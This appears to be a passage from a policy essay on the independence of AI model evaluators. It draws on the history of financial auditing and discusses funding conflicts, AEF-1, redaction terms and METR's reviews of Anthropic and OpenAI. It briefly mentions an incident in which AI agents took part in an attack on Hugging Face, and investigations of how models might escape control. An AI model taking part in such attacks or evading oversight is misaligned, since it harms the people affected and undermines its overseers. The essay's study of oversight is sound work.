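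Andersen's partners knew Enron's accounting was aggressive. In February 2001, a group of them met to discuss whether to keep it as a client. According to an internal email about the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year, and the partners decided to keep Enron. The following month, Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its experts on accounting standards, off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections to its accounts.

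Koivula and Tlaie conclude from the Enron case that financial dependence undermines oversight. They stress the consulting fees Enron paid Andersen, but even without them Andersen would have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose.

Andersen also had a great deal to lose by being lenient. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002 because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then clients had left and the firm had collapsed. Enron provided well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a partner who cared only about the whole firm should have given up the client. But the fees mattered far more to the Houston office and to the partners who managed the account, so the F in the illustration can be large for the person who signs the report even if it is small for the firm.

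### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Apart from creating the PCAOB to inspect audit firms, it changed the relationship between auditors and clients in several ways:

- An auditor may not sell a listed client certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial software, and internal auditing. It may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.
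- The partner in charge of an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand over to others after five years. The firm can stay.
- A committee of directors who are independent of management must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work.
- A firm cannot audit a company for a year after someone who worked on the audit becomes its chief executive or takes one of its senior finance jobs.

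Companies still pay their auditors and can replace them.

Later research gives only mixed support for these remedies. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found no link between large consulting fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and fees for financial software or internal auditing, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because an auditor who also does a client's taxes understands the business better. These are correlations, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ in other ways, but they suggest that the ban did less good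 than the Enron story implies.

The evidence is mixed on whether changing the partner who leads an audit improves it. In China, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found that auditors corrected more errors in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A partner may be more careful when a colleague will soon review the files. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021), using confidential American data from the PCAOB, found little sign that audits got worse as a partner's term went on or improved when a new partner arrived.

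Independent audit committees seem to have helped, although managers kept some of their influence. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright (2010) interviewed experienced auditors, who said the committees had become much more active and knowledgeable. Many also said that management still largely decided which auditors to hire and dismiss. An AI developer could have independent directors choose its evaluators, but the directors would probably rely on the safety staff to judge which evaluators were good.

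Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of these reforms changed both who pays the auditor and who chooses it. Their mixed results are therefore little evidence against more radical changes.

### Developers' money

California's new licensing law follows the financial model. According to the text in GovBuddy, an IVO can take payment from the developer it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. Illinois has a similar rule for its compulsory audits. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but the auditor still has an interest in winning next year's contract.

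SB 813 lets the state agency do more, because the criteria must consider whether an IVO ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. The agency could borrow a rule from the international ethics code for accountants. If one listed client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must disclose this and have another accountant review the audit. After five such years, it must normally resign. But a specialist that assessed only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15 per cent, and there may not be that many. Large accounting firms could meet the rule easily because most of their income comes from elsewhere.

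A large firm can have other business with the developer it evaluates, however. Accenture, whose subsidiary Faculty is negotiating to evaluate Anthropic's models, announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025. The two companies planned to sell Claude-based products and services to other businesses and to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. A damaging report on Claude could make those products and services harder to sell. The partnership seems hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with developers.

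Anthropic accounts for a tiny part of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion a year, but this gives little reassurance, because Enron also accounted for a tiny part of Andersen's revenue. It would be more reassuring to know that Faculty's evaluators have no share in the joint group's profits, and that no manager with a sales target can decide their pay or assignments.

Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that evaluators' funding and personal ties will be useful to opponents of AI regulation, who can point out that some people who lobby for compulsory evaluations have links to the organisations that would sell them. He wants evaluation companies to become more like ordinary businesses, less attached to a political mission, and to work for clients that have no stake in the evaluation industry, such as government institutes and civil-society groups. The political risk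 is real, but if government institutes can't afford the work, these companies will probably end up selling evaluations to developers.

### Evaluators without fees

METR accepts no payment for its capability evaluations or its reviews of developers' own risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page. Donors have committed about $71 million to METR instead.

METR does accept free use of developers' models, though. OpenAI gave it about $400,000 in credits to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a summary of a press report.

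The credits were worth about 0.6 per cent of METR's donor commitments, so METR could have paid for them if OpenAI had refused. The gift seems too small to influence the result much, and charging investigators would give them a reason to investigate less. If evaluators came to rely on such gifts for all their work, the developer could pressure them by delaying renewals. Paying for the credits from a common fund would avoid this.

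The investigators used the credits to have AI agents read the records. The agents ran on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If models in that family tend to miss a certain kind of misconduct, the investigation could miss it too. Repeating some of the reading with a second developer's model would be a sensible check, whoever paid for it.

The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes METR's financial independence as having shifted the problem, because METR can still lose its access to unreleased models. In the illustration, F for METR is the research it could no longer do, rather than lost fees. That loss may put less pressure on METR than having to cover a payroll would, but F is still above zero.

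### Where the donors' money comes from

Charitable funding also creates conflicts of interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. According to Stan, its next wave of funding, $40 billion a year, depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies.

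If those listings go badly, the field's donors will have less to give away. An investigator at Redwood who found something alarming at one of the companies would therefore be working against those donors' financial interests. The link to any particular grant is weak, because one report would have to lower a share price and the donor would then have to cut that grant rather than another. This pressure is much less direct than the pressure on an auditor whose contract the developer can cancel at short notice.

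*Who Funds the Watchdogs* says METR has deliberately spread its funding across donors. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR's current donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual AI safety network. This spread protects METR from the loss of any one donor.

Donors could also push findings in the opposite direction, toward overstating risk. Many of them give because they believe AI may be catastrophic, and they might lose interest in an evaluator that kept reporting low risk. Critics of the industry mostly worry about leniency, but someone who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk could reasonably raise this concern too.

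### AEF-1 on conflicts of interest

The evaluators have written the rules they must follow on these matters, as often happens in a young profession. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, dates from 4 December 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* says that METR staff contributed to the standard, and the Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the early adopters.

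AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, with a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. Its main provisions on conflicts of interest work as follows:

- Section 2.2 concerns control. The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A developer could not set up a subsidiary, have it evaluate a model and call the result independent under AEF-1.
- Section 2.4 concerns disclosure. The evaluator must have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation. It sets out several particular kinds of conflict.
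- Section 2.4(3) covers ownership. An evaluator must disclose a stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it.
- Section 2.4(5) covers employment. The evaluator must answer whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or for one of its direct competitors.

The control rule excludes certain evaluators, while the disclosure rules leave readers to decide how much a conflict matters. Disclosure takes little effort and keeps experienced people in the field, but it works only if the evaluator discloses the right things and readers know how to interpret them.

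### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has published two long criticisms of the Forum. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), maps the ties of the Forum's twelve member organisations to AI companies, wealthy investors and charities. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

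Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity that funded the inspectors of oil companies. He also judges METR by its own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He expects defenders to reply that some of the investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point, because he objects to the structure rather than to anyone's intentions, and because an evaluator must also look independent to the public.

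Bak-Coleman's map shows that the ties exist, but not that they have changed any findings. METR has published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic, including that one of the company's risk reports did not support its main claim. Bak-Coleman's argument about public trust is stronger, because even an honest evaluator could fail to persuade a sceptical public if everyone involved once worked for the same few companies and funders.

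After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. This is the only reply he describes, and it didn't satisfy him. In his second article, published on 3 December, he compares AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest policies of medical journals and calls it "Swiss cheese".

His first objection is to the word "simultaneously" in section 2.4(5). An evaluator who left the developer last month, just finished consulting for it, or holds a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

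He gives three cases. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A contributor to Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of persuasion by AI. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his recent employment at OpenAI.

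The first case partly counts in METR's favour, since Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosure. Readers could take the talks into account even though the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. The general wording of section 2.4 is also broad enough to cover a job offer. But a less careful evaluator could follow the checklist, leave out any job talks and still appear to have met the standard.

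His next objection is that section 2.2 bars control by the developer but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not stop the arrangement. The main worry is that Goodfire might be unfairly harsh, rather than lenient, or that OpenAI would share less with it for fear of helping a rival. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. In American cardiology, by contrast, experts with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss a guideline but may not vote on the relevant recommendations.

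Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lax on ties to family, friends and colleagues. In his hypothetical example, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation organisation, and then evaluates the company while his sister offers him a well-paid job there. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this. The founder's father has invested in the company and also funds the evaluator through his charity, which illustrates Bak-Coleman's further complaint that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with a developer's control over future access.

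Most of this would be easy to fix. The Forum could ask about the previous four years instead of the present, add job offers and siblings to the checklist, and require evaluators to ask their large donors about AI investments. Barring people with a conflict from the final judgement, while letting them contribute expertise, would be a reasonable step beyond disclosure. But disclosure doesn't reduce the problem of future access. Every evaluator wants to be invited back, and a reader who knows this still can't tell which sentences the evaluator softened because of it. Only the developer, or a government, can remove the developer's power to refuse access.

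### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay a share of their investment in general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors so that companies do not choose their own. The suggested contribution is 0.05 per cent of capital spending, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts with what large American companies pay for financial audits.

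If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million a year, more than double the total donors have committed to METR. Contributions would rise with spending on AI, so funding for assessments would grow as there was more to assess.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Its independence would also help with competition law, since rivals that jointly choose their own inspectors could attract suspicion. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to set minimum qualifications for assessors, move them to a different company after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial funding.

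Basing contributions on capital spending would favour companies that rent computing power over those that build their own data centres, because rental payments mostly don't count as capital spending. Google would pay a lot, while Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power, might pay little. A levy on total spending on computing power, owned or rented, would be fairer.

The bigger difficulty is that companies would join voluntarily. If five companies contributed equally to the fund, one that disliked a report could threaten to leave and cut the budget by a fifth. Leaving would be less targeted than cancelling a contract, because it would hurt all the assessors rather than only the one who wrote the report. A compulsory levy would remove this threat. In American financial auditing, listed companies and brokers already have to pay the fees that fund the PCAOB.

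### Assignment by a regulator

A regulator could assign the auditors, whether or not it also collected the money to pay them. This option is the closest to the Gujarat experiment. The federal framework that Anthropic published includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so at least one large developer accepts the idea in principle.

In May 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings. A board would assign an agency to give each complex financial product its first rating, so that banks could no longer shop around. The final law replaced this with a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never adopted the system. Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed business would have less reason to do good work. The Gujarat researchers addressed this problem by checking auditors' work and paying more for accuracy. But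 accuracy takes years to measure for a bond rating, and may be impossible to measure for an assessment of a rare catastrophe.

Assigning auditors can protect their independence, but it doesn't ensure that there are enough of them. Nearly all English local councils let a central body appoint their auditors and set the fees, so a council can't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. The body still has to find enough firms willing to do the work. Of 467 audits for the financial year 2022–23, auditors finished only five by the September 2023 deadline.

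A government that wanted its country's AI companies to grow quickly might also deliberately give the difficult cases to evaluators known to be lenient. Random selection from a list of qualified organisations would make this harder, as long as the government didn't also control who got on the list.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What a harsh report could cost the evaluator | Main difficulty |
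|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fees | The developer | Future fees and access | The developer can replace a critic |
| Donations | The developer decides whom to admit | Future access | Donors may have stakes in AI or strong views about it |
| Voluntary common fund | The fund | Some of the fund's money, if a company leaves | Companies can refuse to join or cooperate |
| Compulsory levy, with assignment by a regulator | The regulator, ideally at random | Little, if the regulator is independent | Needs a law, enough evaluators and a way to check their work |

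The last arrangement seems clearly the best for compliance audits. The results of these audits are easy to check, and the Gujarat experiment gives some reason to expect honest reports and better conduct if a regulator repeats a sample of the audits. For open-ended investigations of how a model might escape control, random assignment could send a company the wrong specialist. A fund that chose investigators for their expertise would suit that work better, provided companies had to let the investigators in.

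Until a law requires either, a developer could make a smaller change by itself. It could sign a multi-year contract that guarantees the evaluator's access and any payment, and that doesn't let the developer end it because of what the evaluator finds. In the illustration, a five-year contract would protect the whole $1 million that the evaluator risked by reporting honestly. The evaluator would face the same pressure again as renewal approached, so the developer would do better to let someone else decide who gets the next contract.

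## What an embedded evaluator may see and publish

Even an evaluator that has secure funding and works inside the company may be unable to tell the public what it learned, because the evidence that best supports a judgement about risk is often evidence that a rival would want.

Suppose a developer's models start to improve twice as fast as before, and most of the gain comes from one stage of training. To judge whether the speed-up will last, an evaluator needs to know which stage it is and how much more the developer can get out of it. A competitor with the same information could move its own researchers to that stage, even without the developer's code. Publishing even a single percentage, such as that stage's share of the gain, could therefore erase the developer's lead and speed up the whole industry, which is the danger the evaluator is there to study.

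But if Larkspur removes the percentage, readers have only the evaluator's word. This may satisfy people who already trust the evaluator, but a sceptical legislator has nothing to examine, and an academic can't spot a mistake. Cotra also sees a longer-term problem, since the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

### The negotiations of October 2026

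In September Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later Anthropic announced its three tiers.

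The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that developers already use, which can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" means everything that isn't already public, the developer can block publication of most of the evidence.

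Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluation firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models work and built a working relationship with it.

This is only a partial denial, and it protects new firms the least. A new firm may need to publish a critical report to show that it is independent, but Anthropic can block the report and also decides when the firm has earned the right to publish without approval.

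OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and to let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. METR and Redwood did not have the right to disclose this in their summer pilot at OpenAI, so either the pilot was an exception or OpenAI had changed its practice since August.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

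METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the clearest example so far of what an evaluator with a lot of access can and can't tell the public. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided, which included:

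- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- historical data on the efficiency of algorithms and on the strength of models at different stages of training
- figures for computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents
- staff surveys and internal analyses, including forecasts for a future model
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration met with METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR was therefore interpreting Anthropic's measurements rather than making its own.

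METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

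That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

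METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write an experiment 12 times as quickly may still have to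 wait a week for it to run.

Some of the METR staff who worked on the assessment also disagreed with the estimate of about two, though most accepted it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact, and no rule on redactions would have helped. A developer that can narrow an investigation can prevent an unwelcome finding. METR disclosed the change in its own account of the project. It also disclosed that the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic was offered one and declined, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

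### What readers could check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

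Bot Mutiny lists the hidden evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The effect on a reader varied from question to question:

| Question | What METR could publish | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Are the models improving faster? | Growth in AECI, its interval and the alternative estimates | Key intermediate measures, and figures for each stage of training |
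| How much is due to AI? | A rough share of 80 per cent, with interviews and polls | The share at each stage of training |
| How much is due to better algorithms? | General statements | The estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Could progress become faster still? | A judgement that no significant bottleneck was visible for the next 12 months | The details of the bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

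An outsider can test released models and recalculate part of the trend. But Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Three of them finished training between July and October, and nobody outside Anthropic could run them to confirm their scores. Outsiders will be able to check those scores if Anthropic releases the models, so part of this problem may be temporary.

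The hidden evidence does not seem to have changed METR's view of the current pace much, since AECI alone gave 1.9 and the overall judgement was about 2. A reader who distrusts it can still rely on the published estimates, though these are uncertain.

Readers are less able to judge whether progress will speed up further. METR said that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its latest view. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have interpreted it differently, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, METR acknowledged that it had not achieved transparency about the evidence, and that the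 public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

The access was still useful because it let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which an outsider with only the public version could not have done. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

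### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

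The roadmap argument is strong for a description of a new training method, and it has some force even for a bare number, as the Larkspur example suggests. It is weaker for evidence that progress might slow down, because a rival learns less about how to go faster from hearing where Anthropic expects to get stuck. That information could still save the rival some wasted effort.

Readers can't tell how much each reason contributed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and it had a commercial motive to hide the same details whether or not they were dangerous. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

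Brinsa objects that the public got the verdict late and without the evidence. If each model helps to build the next, the months between an internal advance and its disclosure may be when oversight matters most. Mowshowitz is more forgiving, and would have preferred fewer redactions but would accept them if the report could not have been released otherwise. He also backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to use the subpoena to get the full report.

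It would be a mistake to judge Anthropic's embedding pledge by this report. McCandlish said that the work began well before the pledge and was separate from it. The terms were different as well, and they varied between METR's other projects at Anthropic that autumn:

| Work | Access | Anthropic's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Included 10 business days of testing through the model's programming interface | Could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
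| Review of the section on misalignment in the August risk report, October | The internal version of the report only | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| Terms announced on 15 October | Close to an employee's | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public | For later work |

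Anthropic had the broadest power over the October review and made no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe that review as relatively lightweight, and they had seen much less secret information. A report without redactions may therefore mean only that the evaluator had little access, so counting redactions is a poor way to compare developers.

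The terms announced in October would be a considerable improvement if Anthropic applies them as described. They let Anthropic require only narrowly defined redactions, whereas in the November report it could remove anything non-public. How much this helps will depend on whether the permitted redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts, which were among the evidence missing in November. METR's first major report under these terms will be a better test of the pledge.

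### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which METR published on 26 August, took place under much greater time pressure. Three researchers visited OpenAI for six days in total, so they had at most 18 working days on site between them, compared with the equivalent of nearly 140 for METR's team at Anthropic.

According to Reuters, the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on their third and last visit. If they had stopped after two days, as originally planned, they would have reported on an incomplete record, perhaps without knowing how much was missing. An investigator's contract should therefore let the work continue until the record is complete rather than end it on a fixed date.

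Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the AI agents they had used for much of the analysis often produced output that was wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, as Mother Jones reports. Overconfidence makes the other faults worse, because the researcher has no warning about which summaries to check.

Investigators of large AI incidents will probably have to keep using agents to summarise transcripts, since no small team can read everything that hundreds of agents write. They can at least measure how often the summaries miss something important. If they read a random sample of 200 transcripts themselves and found important omissions in 30 of the summaries, they could report an error rate of about 15 per cent. Readers would then know how far to trust a claim such as "we found no other cases".

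OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said the report left out nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

They also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The worry was reasonable because they were there by invitation, and a harsher report might have deprived the public of the next investigation. But readers can't tell which sentences it affected. In November, METR made the related admission that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Rules about redaction don't cover what evaluators choose not to write. To address that, evaluators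 would need a right to return that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

### Keeping the developer's secrets

Developers will show evaluators more if they expect fewer leaks. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to visible only to particular staff, and marks documents and chat channels with their level so that nobody has to remember it. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's answers.

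New METR staff practise handling awkward questions, and the organisation keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting secrets in the names of calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and betting on prediction markets about subjects on which staff may have inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can let a listener work out by elimination what access it does have.

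These measures contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time. Developers that let evaluators stay permanently could reasonably ask for a Type II examination, which also tests whether the controls work over a period of months.

Confidentiality limits what the public can learn in ways besides redaction. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to a particular capability, except in official communications. A researcher who had seen something alarming at one company could not hint at it when a legislator asked a general question. METR also restricts information about sensitive projects to the people working on them, so a researcher who knows that one developer lacks an important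 precaution may not know that another has already adopted it.

A ban on evaluators working at two developers at once could help or hurt, depending on whether it applies to individuals or organisations. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban that applied to organisations would shut it out of one of them. A ban that applied only to individuals would be more reasonable, because a developer has good grounds to object if someone who reads its training code one day is working at a rival the next.

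Observers are harder to justify. An employee who watches the evaluators can stop them from copying a file, but can also see what they suspect and warn the managers involved. Staff are unlikely to speak freely with a colleague taking notes, which is why METR asked for private interviews. Larkspur could instead give evaluators company laptops that block copying and record which files they open. Its security team could hold those records and share them with the managers under assessment only if it suspected a leak.

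### Protecting staff who talk to evaluators

Employees may know about undocumented problems, but they take a risk in discussing them. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He later said he had removed anything sensitive from a document about safety precautions and then shared it with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him because of his earlier complaints about its security. Whoever was right, employees who are unsure what is confidential have good reason to say nothing.

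Inviting employees to talk to evaluators helps, but those who do may still be identified. Apollo sometimes needs OpenAI to attest to what an employee has told Apollo. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that a monitor was off for a week, managers may guess who mentioned it, especially since OpenAI chose which staff Apollo could interview. Asking for several months of monitoring logs would be safer, because the request would not point to a particular week or person.

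California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. It does not list embedded evaluators among those recipients. Embedded evaluators are also not employees of the developer, so they may lack the same protection when they report a danger themselves.

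Legislators could let embedded evaluators both receive and make protected reports. Until then, a developer could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for answering an evaluator's questions truthfully. The evaluator could also give staff a way to make contact outside the company's systems, since managers can read messages sent on a company laptop.

### What would make a redacted report worth more

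Readers need to know when a developer has removed material from a report, because otherwise they can't tell a report missing ten pages from an intact one. METR's November report shows how an evaluator can also describe the type of evidence removed and identify the conclusions that depend on it. It would help if the evaluator added what it would have believed about each conclusion from the public evidence alone. If Larkspur's evaluator wrote that hidden evidence raised its confidence in a coming speed-up from 40 to 70 per cent, readers could decide how much of that rise to accept. Team members who disagreed could give their own figures.

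This still leaves readers trusting one organisation. The most valuable addition would be a second reader for the full report and the evidence behind it. Another evaluator could do this under the same confidentiality rules and publish a short statement of whether it agreed. For METR's report, it could have checked the judgement about bottlenecks without revealing them to Anthropic's rivals.

A regulator with full reports from every developer could compare them and notice that one company lacked a precaution the others had. Evaluators working on separate confidential projects might miss this. The FRONTIER Act would give the government the full reports of licensed verifiers, while Illinois receives only redacted copies. The federal approach is clearly better on this point, provided the agency has staff who can understand the reports and can keep them secure, since a collection of every leading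 developer's secrets would attract spies.

Piper and Mowshowitz suggest a subpoena from Congress, which could get the November report from Anthropic without a new law. But this would protect the secrets less well than giving the report to an agency, because a member of Congress who reads them aloud in a committee hearing can't be sued for it. A subpoena would also be a single demand by politicians who have other work, whereas a regulator could read each report as it arrived.

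Someone other than the developer should also settle disputes over redactions. Larkspur could propose a redaction and give its reasons. An expert both sides agreed on in advance could then decide whether the passage would help a competitor, and could order a less revealing version, such as a range instead of an exact figure. Under Anthropic's October terms, METR can publicly complain about a redaction, but the passage stays out.

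Redactions should also expire. The Evaluator Forum's conditions call for a time-limited process, which suits AI because technical secrets lose their value quickly. If Anthropic's rivals have found the same improvements by late 2027, hiding them will no longer slow anyone down. Publishing the missing pages then would be too late to affect decisions about the models of 2026, but it would let other researchers check whether METR had interpreted the evidence well and better judge how far to trust its next redacted report.

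## Whether accreditation makes auditors competent, and whether there are enough of them

Readers of a redacted report can't check all the evidence, so they must rely on the auditor's skill. A government can give them some reason to trust that skill by approving auditors before they start work and inspecting them afterwards. The United States has done this with the accountants of listed companies for more than 20 years, and European governments have approved private certifiers of medical devices since the 1990s. New York City, by contrast, has required audits of AI hiring tools without approving the auditors.

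### Inspecting the accountants

An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Registration mostly involves supplying information about the firm's clients, fees, staff and quality controls. More than 1,600 firms are registered, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*. In November 2026 the PCAOB warned 97 of them that they were delinquent and about to lose their registration, so registration is weak evidence that a firm is meeting its obligations.

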